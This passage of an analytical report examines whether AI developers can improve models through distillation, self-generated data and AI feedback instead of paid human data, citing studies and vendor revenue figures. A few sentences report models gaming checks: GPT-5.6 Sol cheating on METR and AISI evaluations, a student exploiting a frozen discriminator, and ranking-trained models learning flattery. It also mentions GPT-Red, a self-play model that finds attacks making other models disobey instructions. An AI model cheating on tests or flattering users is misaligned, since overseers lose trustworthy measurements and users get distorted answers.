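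Both experiments still began with demonstrations. On-policy distillation mostly helps the student choose among steps it could already produce, and the teacher can't score a correct step that the student never writes. That fits Lambert's description of copying as a way to seed behaviour. The results count against his emphasis on reinforcement learning, since distillation from a better teacher beat it at a tenth of the cost. But the teacher and the student both came from the Qwen family, and Alibaba had already paid to train the teacher.

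### Many specialist teachers and one student

Lambert expects post-training to depend more on multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which uses reinforcement learning to make the teachers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi does this. Xiaomi first fine-tunes one model on demonstrations from every subject. It then makes a copy for each subject and trains each copy into a specialist by reinforcement learning. Finally, the original fine-tuned model attempts problems from all the subjects, and the matching specialist scores each attempt token by token.

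Xiaomi's researchers compared this with other ways of combining skills, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They scaled the scores in each subject so that the starting student's score was 0 and the specialist's was 1, then averaged across subjects.

| | Maths (AIME 2026) | Following instructions (IFBench) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Average on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
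| Specialist for that subject | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' attempts | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.824 |
| One reinforcement learning run on all subjects | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.882 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.937 |

The average also includes two tests that the table leaves out. The pattern roughly fits the compounding-error argument. Copying the specialists worked well for following instructions, but it closed only 65 percent of the gap on software tasks, where the model can take up to 50 turns. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference between copying and on-policy distillation on software is 23 problems out of 500, with one attempt per problem for each method.

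The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. A second round on the smaller model needed no outside teacher. The researchers trained new maths and instruction specialists from the merged student and distilled them again, and the student's average rose from 0.937 to 0.986.

Other groups have found on-policy distillation less reliable. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from 8-billion-parameter teachers on a set of agent tasks. Fine-tuning recovered 99.3 percent of the teachers' skill, while multi-teacher on-policy distillation recovered 73.3 percent. This is the opposite of what one would expect for agents from the compounding-error argument. But the student's scores on tests outside those tasks fell 14.8 points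 with fine-tuning and 3.3 points with the on-policy method. *Open-MOPD* (2026) reports that some subjects transfer much worse than others, partly because subjects with longer answers take up more of the training.

Developers use the method anyway, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained this way. Anthropic has accused the developers of the first four (Xiaomi, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot) of distilling Claude. Even if they did, they also did the reinforcement learning that produces specialists, which Lambert says a follower cannot skip.

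### Why Claude can't play this role

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, but the companies that sell the strongest models provide only text, so followers have to use their own models or open ones as teachers. Even then, the teacher and student may split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities awkward to compare.

Even access to a stronger model's probabilities may not be enough. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at maths, the student scored 51.6 percent on AIME 2026, below the 54.5 percent it had scored before any distillation. With a second version of the loss, it scored 0.4 percent. The larger model's probabilities were nearly five times as far from the student's as the specialist's had been, so the student received mostly penalties and its answers narrowed. *Rethinking On-Policy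 Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must also know something new to the student. An in-house specialist easily meets the first condition because it began as a copy of the student.

Followers can work around the missing probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell the student's replies from those of GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for replies that looked like the teacher's. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after plain copying and 50.8 with this method, while the teacher scored 51.7. The second model had to keep learning alongside the student. When the researchers froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by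 writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens. The experiment used chat questions with short answers, so it is weak evidence about long agentic work, where Claude would be most worth copying.

### How much text the campaigns collected

In February Lambert also wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team. For Moonshot and MiniMax he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and he thought a set ten times that size would be reasonable. So he accepted that the two larger campaigns could meaningfully improve a model.

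At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the Olmo set. If Claude had graded one attempt per exchange, DeepSeek could have trained only about one specialist, since Ma and colleagues used 150,000 to 175,000 attempts to train each of theirs.

Anthropic's September counts make this argument much weaker. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July would come to 120 to 300 billion tokens, or enough grading for 70 to 80 specialists. Alibaba's 151 million would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the Olmo set. Although some of those exchanges were customers' requests or data cleaning, and Lambert guessed the number of tokens in each, DeepSeek's traffic can no longer be called "negligible".

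Lambert's better argument is that a lot of text from the strongest model may not be the best text to train on. He says researchers building open reasoning datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, found the same for agents. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on their benchmarks, but its students did worst. The best teacher was the open model GLM 4.7. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so the student would see the commands but little of the thinking behind them. If so, a follower that tricked Claude into showing its reasoning might do better than these researchers did with Codex.

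### What a start is worth

Lambert concedes that distillation can help a great deal when a developer enters a new field. In February he wrote that a lab without a full training pipeline for some skill could get "massive performance boosts" from a frontier model's data. In August he gave the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect prompts, buy answers to them, and have a first fine-tuning set.

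That first set can matter more than its share of the final score suggests, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. A model that makes 16 attempts at each question, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, gets at least one right answer on only 1.6 percent of questions. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a chance of at least 2 percent, which raises that share to 28 percent. A small gain from copying therefore makes about 17 times as many questions useful.

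Raoof and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model fit the view that distillation gives a model a start that reinforcement learning can build on. The model averaged 2.7 percent on three agent benchmarks, and reinforcement learning alone raised it only to 3.6. Fine-tuning on GLM 4.7's attempts raised it to 15.1, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 21.7. Distillation supplied about two thirds of the total gain, so it is hard to call it only a start. But the reinforcement learning took 24 GPUs about 46 hours, and a large developer would use far more computing on that stage, so distillation's share of the gain could be quite different at the frontier.

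A follower can also get started without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one version of R1, called R1-Zero, without any demonstrations. Another option is to let the model attempt a problem many times and fine-tune it on the attempts that pass. But if only 0.1 percent of attempts succeed and each takes 10,000 tokens, the follower has to generate 10 million tokens on average to get one usable demonstration, which a teacher can often supply in 10,000. Lambert himself calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and Chinese developers are short of compute.

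Distillation could save a follower a lot of time even if it contributes only modestly to the final score. Suppose a follower needs four months of reinforcement learning in a new field, wherever its demonstrations come from, and that getting those demonstrations would take three months from people but two weeks from a stronger model. Distillation could then bring the release forward by ten or eleven weeks, even if it accounted for only a tenth of the finished model's score. For a follower six months behind, that would be about 40 percent of the lag. Lambert accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much more quickly, but he doubts that the effect will be easy to measure as a gap in time.

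## The case that a frontier developer can do without new human data

A frontier developer can't distill from a stronger model, because nobody has one. On the optimistic view, it doesn't need one, because its own best model can write problems, attempt them and grade the attempts, and the developer can train the next model on the attempts that pass. This method, called bootstrapping, would let the developer replace paid people with computing power, much as a follower replaces them with the output of another company's model.

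### Why a model can learn from its own attempts

A model can learn from text it wrote itself if a verifier can pick out the correct attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 16 independent attempts give it an 81 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, and the verifier can find the attempt that worked. The model and the verifier together are therefore a better teacher than the model alone. Training on the chosen attempts makes the next model more likely to succeed on its first try, and the developer can then repeat the process on harder problems.

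In this loop, a model proposes tasks and attempts each one many times, a verifier or a model acting as judge selects the good attempts, and the developer trains the next model on them. Without the loop, people would supply the tasks, verifiers, demonstrations, judgments and aims. The loop replaces some of these much better than others.

A model can write tasks in place of people, as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct* by extending a short handwritten list. A developer with a better model can also discard tasks that every attempt solves or that none does. The verifier is harder to replace. A model that invents a maths problem also has to supply the answer, and if the answer is wrong, training will reward the mistake. Some tasks avoid this by starting from the answer. For example, one model can deliberately break working software and another can repair it, with the software's existing tests as the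 verifier. But people wrote the software and the tests, and still decide which kinds of work are worth training on.

Models can also find tasks by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained by self-play to discover new ways of tricking other models into disobeying their instructions. Each successful attack is a task that the defending model failed and that no person had to think of. The card describes using GPT-Red to test the GPT-5.6 models, which doesn't prove that OpenAI trains on the attacks it finds.

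The optimistic case is strongest where a model can learn from many attempts of its own instead of from human demonstrations. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any demonstrations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. These rough numbers suggest that a model's own attempts can replace a lot of learning from human text. Human demonstrations are still useful for problems that the model almost never solves. Epoch AI also says that scaling up post-training requires high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect, and that the speed of building environments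 probably limits how fast developers can scale.

Selecting attempts replaces judgments, but it only works if the selection is accurate. Suppose a share $p$ of the attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of those along with a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are right is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| Attempts that are right | Verifier accepts no wrong attempts | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts |
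|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

A frontier developer learns most from problems its model rarely solves, and on those problems even a verifier that accepts only a few wrong answers can spoil the data. A proof checker accepts almost none, but a test suite can miss errors, and a model acting as judge can be fooled. Models also exploit such flaws. According to the OpenAI system card, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, that it didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12 percent of its cybersecurity samples, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. These were tests, not training, but a model that exploits bugs in a test would probably exploit them in a training environment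 too. So people still have to build and repair the verifiers, even when nobody grades individual answers.

The last step, training the next model, mostly takes computing power. People still have to decide how much of the training to spend on each skill and whether the new model is better than the old one. DeepSeek made a decision of this kind when it added a reward for sticking to one language.

### AI feedback

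No program can check whether an answer is polite, useful or dangerous. Developers used to pay people to compare answers for these qualities, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If a model can make the comparisons instead, the loop covers far more than maths and code.

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make a model harmless without having people label harmful answers (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022). The researchers started with a model they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest.

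The researchers showed the model its own answer to a prompt and one of 16 written principles, and asked it to criticise the answer and then rewrite it. In one of their examples, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked what is harmful about this answer, the model points out that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten answer advises against it. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, in effect using demonstrations it had written itself.

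The second stage replaced people's judgments with a model's. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model read both and answered a multiple-choice question, based on a principle, about which was less harmful. The researchers used the probabilities that model gave the two options as the label for training the reward model. If it gave the first answer 80 percent, the reward model learned to predict 0.8 for that pair, which kept some information about how close the comparison was. Reinforcement learning then worked as it had for InstructGPT.

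Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the model trained on AI labels was less harmful than one trained on human labels. It was also less evasive, because it tended to explain its objections to a request instead of refusing to engage. A page of principles had replaced tens of thousands of harm labels from people. But people wrote those principles, which Bai and colleagues acknowledged choosing in a fairly ad hoc way, and the researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons to keep the model helpful.

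A year later, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, compared human and AI labels directly. For each task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built on people's comparisons and another with a reward model built on comparisons by Google's PaLM 2. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers had PaLM 2 make each comparison twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and averaged the two. People then judged both models' outputs.

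| Task | What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Preferred to the starting model's summary | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the starting model's reply | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent of the time for helpful conversation. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human ones.

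These results are less useful to a frontier developer than they look, because the labels came from the largest version of PaLM 2 and the students were the smallest version. A frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from. The test in which the labelling model was the same size as the student is more relevant. People still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68 percent of the time. So a model can improve by learning from the judgments of a model its own size, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a good summary than to write one. But the raters could easily judge a summary of a Reddit post. A frontier developer would need its model to judge work that its own staff find hard to judge, and the experiment didn't test that.

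Developers now combine AI and human data in training. DeepSeek used V3 to compare answers when training R1. To train GPT-5.6 against biological misuse, OpenAI used synthetic, semi-synthetic and real examples, seeded from threat scenarios it had curated to cover a range of dangerous agents. This resembles Constitutional AI, which also turns a small amount of chosen guidance into a large amount of training data. But OpenAI still uses human data, since the system card lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the data that went into GPT-5.6.

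Some of this human input costs nothing. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router that decides whether a question goes to a fast model or a slower reasoning one. According to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. OpenAI now claims a billion active users. A developer with that many might save money by hiring far fewer contractors, but it would still depend on people to show it what a good answer is, so the loop wouldn't be self-sufficient.

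### Making a cheaper model or a better one

A developer that talks about training on a model's output may have made a smaller model nearly as good as its best, or a model better than its best. Making the smaller model is ordinary distillation inside one company, and it takes less new human data because the company has already paid for the data that trained the large model. Only a model that beats the developer's best would show that the frontier can advance without new human input.

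OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, shows how easily the two claims can be confused. It has three models, of which Sol is the strongest and Luna the cheapest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI said in a video that Sol had post-trained Luna by itself. A researcher gave Sol a short prompt telling it to find the right training configurations, pick suitable GPUs, launch the script, and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

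Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, then explained that most of the training configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted it to the smaller model and run the job. He estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, which he still thought was "a huge deal".

So Sol saved about four person-weeks of skilled work, which is different from replacing human data. The Decoder's account of Liu's explanation and the prompt doesn't include Sol writing Luna's tasks, demonstrations or verifiers, or judging Luna's answers. If Luna trained on material OpenAI had gathered for Sol, the company reused human input it had already bought.

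Luna is also weaker than Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), it scored 51.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of several abilities, while Sol scored 58.9 and the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, scored 54.8. Luna did beat GPT-5.5 on a test of long professional tasks, 50.3 to 46.9, at a fifth of Sol's price per token. This is a good result for a cheap model, and it fits the claim that a developer can bring a smaller model close to its best one. It doesn't show whether Sol could have trained a model better than Sol.

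The written announcement doesn't mention the Luna episode, but it reports tests of the same skill. On PostTrainBench Lite, one of its self-improvement tests, Sol scored 50.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 38.8 percent. Terra, the middle model, scored 51.5 percent, slightly higher than Sol, the strongest. OpenAI's system card does not rate Sol, Terra or Luna as "High" in AI self-improvement, and METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

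Sol also worked on the system that runs it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and Sol checks them all at once instead of producing them one by one. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, started its training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. A better draft model makes Sol faster but no more capable, because Sol still checks every token. The speed helps bootstrapping indirectly, because if the same hardware can produce 15 percent more tokens, a developer can make 15 percent more attempts at each problem.

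GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, fits the claim about the frontier better. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the company developed techniques for training "larger and more powerful models with data derived from smaller models". But OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* credits these techniques with better steerability, understanding of nuance and conversation. The company described GPT-4.5 as its next step in scaling unsupervised learning, which means pretraining a bigger model. Most likely, the smaller models' data taught GPT-4.5 how to behave, while most of its extra knowledge came from pretraining. That would still save a frontier developer from buying a full set of human demonstrations and judgments for each new generation.

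There is less evidence for the more ambitious claim about GPT-5. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, describes synthetic data as becoming essential and lists a segment on how it "powered" the model. OpenAI's written announcement of GPT-5 doesn't mention synthetic data. GPT-5 was clearly better than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and with thinking switched on, its answers were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. If o3 or another earlier model wrote the data behind much of that gain, GPT-5 would be a case of a model overtaking its teachers. Establishing that would require knowing which model wrote the data, how much of it OpenAI used, and how GPT-5 would have performed without it.

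The teacher may also have been larger than the student. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, and separately says a developer could plausibly use a larger model to write synthetic data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did that, part of GPT-5's improvement came from distilling a larger internal model, and the next larger model would still need another source of data.

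Xiaomi's second round of specialist training, which improved its model without an outside teacher, is better documented than any of these. But that model was small and far from the frontier, and it was learning skills that stronger models already had.

### Who chooses the aims

To do without people entirely, a developer would also have to hand over to AI the choice of what to train for. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how far it is from that. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation now runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents write code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot equipment, and their success rates generally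 rose between January and July.

The agents still need a lot of help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens that agents produced. That is weak evidence that people do the planning, since an important decision can take a single sentence, but OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

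Anthropic went further in June. According to The Decoder, it said that people now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, although it agreed that no AI system can yet design its own successor without human help. That small percentage could still include most of the decisions that matter, such as which skills the next model should have. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also describes as working under human supervision.

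## The case that the frontier still needs new human input

Even as OpenAI hands more of its research to agents, frontier developers are spending more on training material made by people. Those who doubt that the frontier can do without new human data treat this spending as their main evidence. They argue that frontier developers train their models on what people produce, and followers then distil from those models. A follower that copies Claude gets some of what Anthropic paid experts to write. Distillation lets followers acquire that work cheaply, but someone still has to produce it first.

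### What developers pay for human data

Mercor, a three-year-old start-up, recruits lawyers, doctors and engineers to make AI training material. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026), Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor has told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

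Mercor's gross revenue is what it bills before paying its contractors. They receive 60 to 70 percent of the total, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (2026). Gross revenue overstates what Mercor earns but is the right figure for judging how much developers spend.

The table adds figures for three other vendors and for the whole market. The Handshake figure comes from The Information, the micro1 figure from TechCrunch as cited by Inc. Russia, and the Surge figure from Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. The market total comes from *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge.

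| Vendor | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Financial documents; gross |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | June 2026 | Chief executive's claim; gross |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year | 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances; gross |
| micro1 | $500 million a year | August 2026 | One person familiar with its finances; gross |
| Surge | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Company's figure; contractors' pay is its largest cost |
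| All vendors | Over $10 billion | 2025 | Rough estimates by investors and insiders |

The yearly rates project recent revenue over twelve months. Mercor's rate of $2 billion a year implies about $167 million in June, compared with an average of about $102 million a month in the first half of the year, so the rate reflects revenue after rapid growth. Adding the rows together could count some revenue twice, because vendors sometimes hire each other. Mercor moved into this business after Scale AI, an older vendor, asked it for 1,200 software engineers.

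The $10 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with reported vendor revenue. Scale reportedly expected about $2 billion in 2025, including its other businesses, and The Information's figures imply that Mercor took about $360 million. If Surge only repeated its 2024 revenue, the three total about $3.6 billion. Surge's growth, dozens of smaller vendors and the developers' own hiring could make up the rest, or the estimate could be too high. Even the lower figure is more than developers would probably spend on data they didn't need.

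Chinese vendors seem to sell far less. One had orders of "just $30 million", about 5 percent of what Mercor billed in six months, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* (2026). That fits the idea that followers copy models while frontier developers pay people. But followers may also be buying American human data directly. Vendors can sell the same ready-made dataset to several customers, and Inc. Russia reports a dispute over sales to Chinese developers. Ali Ansari, the founder of micro1, said his company doesn't make such sales but some competitors do, and that the results were already visible in Kimi K3. This is weak evidence because he was accusing his own rivals. If he is right, though, Moonshot had a source of expert data besides Claude, and some of K3's gains from that data would look to outsiders like the result of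 distillation.

### What the money buys

OpenAI paid contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. Developers still buy both kinds of data, but vendors' growth now comes from material for checking a model's work, including training environments. Contrary Research dates the shift towards environments to 2024, and by August 2026 Surge was marketing them as its biggest product. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year, almost as much as Surge's 2024 revenue.

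Part of the reason is that rankings are a crude signal. A model trained on them can learn to flatter users, which is easier than learning to check facts. A demonstration is more informative, but it shows only one way to do the task. A verifier can score any number of attempts, including ones its maker would never have thought of.

When no program can check an answer, the usual verifier is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading it. If a developer orders rubrics to improve its model's medical advice, the vendor starts by dividing up the field. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told The Verge that for consulting this would mean listing the industries a firm serves, then the types of consulting it does in each, then the types of report it writes. In medicine, one entry might be emergencies at home. A doctor then writes a question a user might ask, such as what to do about an unresponsive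 neighbour, and lists what a good answer must contain.

OpenAI has published a rubric for this question in a medical benchmark, with 19 criteria that include advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. People who write rubrics told The Verge that refining one can easily take ten hours or more. Surge's subsidiary advertises $75 to $150 an hour for medical specialists, so a doctor who spent ten hours on a rubric would earn $750 to $1,500.

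During reinforcement learning, a grader, which can itself be a model, checks each answer from the model being trained against the list. If all 19 criteria count equally, an answer that meets 12 of them scores 0.63 and one that meets 8 scores 0.42. The doctor never sees either answer. AI feedback has replaced the doctor's judgment of individual answers, but not the decision about what a good answer contains.

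People in the data industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run. If experts are paid $1,000 per rubric, 100,000 rubrics would require $100 million in pay. The developer's bill would be about $150 million if two thirds of it goes to the experts.

Vendors also build environments to order. Alex Ratner, who runs the vendor Snorkel AI, said customers sometimes want a clone of Salesforce or DoorDash, but often want an environment specific to one business. These environments need detailed checks too. Aakash Sabharwal of Scale said that when a model has to send an email, checking whether the email arrived isn't enough. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune for this kind of work, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

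### Why a better model might still need experts

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told The Verge that AI developers were spending more than ever on human data, and that their gains came from datasets made for increasingly specific uses. If the developers are right about where they are heading, he said, models should instead need less human data as they improve, until developers no longer need people in the process. He predicted that getting good human data in each field would become the main bottleneck.

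Foody's reason was that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", meaning that a model trained on one kind of task improves at similar tasks but not much at distant ones. If so, a developer that wants a model to do tax returns has to buy tax rubrics, even if the model is already good at accounting.

Kang and Foody said this in late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, but Mercor's sales have not fallen as a result. Foody claimed a yearly sales rate of $500 million in September 2025 and $2 billion the following summer. When Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, though he has a commercial interest in that view because he sells such knowledge.

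His more interesting argument is that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that no model has by nature: how people do a task, and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A stronger teacher would not help with the second kind, because no amount of skill reveals a company's refund policy. But the company could put the policy in the model's instructions without training it. Training is more likely to be necessary for standards that staff apply well but have never written down.

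### Receiving a teacher's data second-hand

If followers rely on the frontier's human data, some of that data should show up in what teacher models write. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Developers use special markers to separate the user's words from the model's in a conversation, and these markers usually first appear after pretraining, when the model is trained to be an assistant. The researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. It made up a user's question and often an answer.

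The researchers chose models with public training data so that they could search it for the sources of the generated text. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and compared them with the 939,000 examples used in its supervised fine-tuning. They used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to a training example was above 0.95.

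One sample asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and offered five options. A training example had the same question, working and correct answer, 5184, but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only about 0.70 for similarity of spelling, so the usual test for copied text, which has a threshold of 0.9, would have missed the match. The researchers estimate that such tests undercount memorised data by at least a factor of ten. They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning repeated its training questions, and that a fresh base model trained on recovered data achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

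Barbero and colleagues conclude that a student trained on a model's output may be partly training on the material its teacher learned from. This supports the claim that distillation passes human data along, but the evidence has gaps. The method requires control over the markers, which companies selling closed models don't normally allow. A follower buying answers from Claude sends its own questions, and the experiment doesn't show how much of Anthropic's data the replies would contain. The recovered text also came from OLMo 2's training set, which people may not have written. The method recovers only questions and answers, while much of the new spending goes on rubrics and environments, which a student doesn't get by copying text.

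### More readers or a stronger teacher

*More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) is a rare direct comparison of human data with a better teacher. It comes from Glasp, a service on which people highlight passages of web pages as they read. Nakayashiki and Watanabe wanted to predict which sentences readers would highlight. They could ask frontier models directly, use those models as teachers for a small model, or train the small model on more readers' highlights.

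They repeatedly split each page's readers into two random halves, then scored rankings of the page's sentences by how near the top they put the ones that one half had highlighted most. A perfect ranking would score 1. Ranking the sentences from first to last scored 0.25, and ranking them by the other half's highlights scored only 0.51.

| Model | Score on 215 pages |
|---|---|
| Best single frontier model, asked directly | 0.374 |
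| Seven frontier models combined, plus sentence position | 0.393 |
| Small model, distilled, then trained on a quarter of the reader pages | 0.381 |
| The same, with half the reader pages | 0.410 |
| The same, with all 819 reader pages | 0.434 |
| The same, with all 819 pages and a stronger teacher | 0.435 |
| Small model, no teacher, 819 reader pages | 0.410 |
| Small model, no teacher, 819 pages and 3,160 more with fewer readers | 0.435 |

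The small model (3 billion parameters) scored 0.024 higher with all the reader pages than with half of them. Switching to a stronger teacher raised its score by 0.001, which could easily be chance. With enough readers, the model matched the distilled version without a teacher.

However, even a much better teacher could have done little in this comparison. The training target ranked sentences by how many readers had marked them and used the teacher's ranking only to break ties. The old and new teachers agreed on 85 percent of the tied pairs, so the switch changed the order of just 8 percent of all pairs, mostly pairs of sentences that no reader had marked. Repeating the initial distillation with the stronger teacher would have been a fairer test, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe didn't do that. Having some teacher did matter when reader data was scarce. Without the initial distillation, breaking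 ties with a teacher instead of by position added 0.014 on the 819 pages.

Their earlier paper, *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), tested distillation without any reader data. An 8-billion-parameter student learned from five frontier models' combined rankings of 10,000 documents. It kept 90 percent of its teacher's advantage over ranking sentences by position. In the October paper's tests, the student scored 0.364, slightly below its teacher's 0.377. The models that did much better than both had learned from reader data.

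This is a narrow result. Both researchers work for Glasp, whose main asset is the readers' highlights. Their sealed test of 131 new pages was too small to confirm the findings, though the small model trained only on readers' highlights again beat the seven combined models, 0.366 to 0.303. The small model's lead over the previous distilled model came from pages on websites it had seen in training. The highlights were also a by-product of ordinary use by unpaid readers, not commissioned work.

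The task also favours human data because the right answer is how readers behave, and a model can be more capable in every other way without knowing what they will do. Judging whether users will like a reply is similar, but proving a theorem is not, because a proof checker can accept a proof that no person would have thought of.

### Whether the spending shows a need

Developers may buy human data simply because it is cheap compared with computing. Contrary Research cites an estimate that AI companies spend 10 to 20 percent as much on data as on computing, though the estimate comes from the head of Turing, which sells data and benefits if people think the market is large. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing and $150 million on human data. The data is worth buying if it improves the model as much as 15 percent more computing would. If the developer's computing budget doubles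 every year, it would have that extra 15 percent about ten weeks later anyway. A developer in a close race would therefore be right to buy the data even if it gained only a ten-week head start.

The case for necessity depends on showing that no amount of computing can replace new human data. The spending figures don't show this, and neither do the cases where developers dropped a vendor. Several left Scale after Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, but all the developers use several suppliers, so none had to go without data. Mercor's forecast is also inconclusive. It expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Those companies could still be spending more than they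 do now if other customers' spending grows faster.

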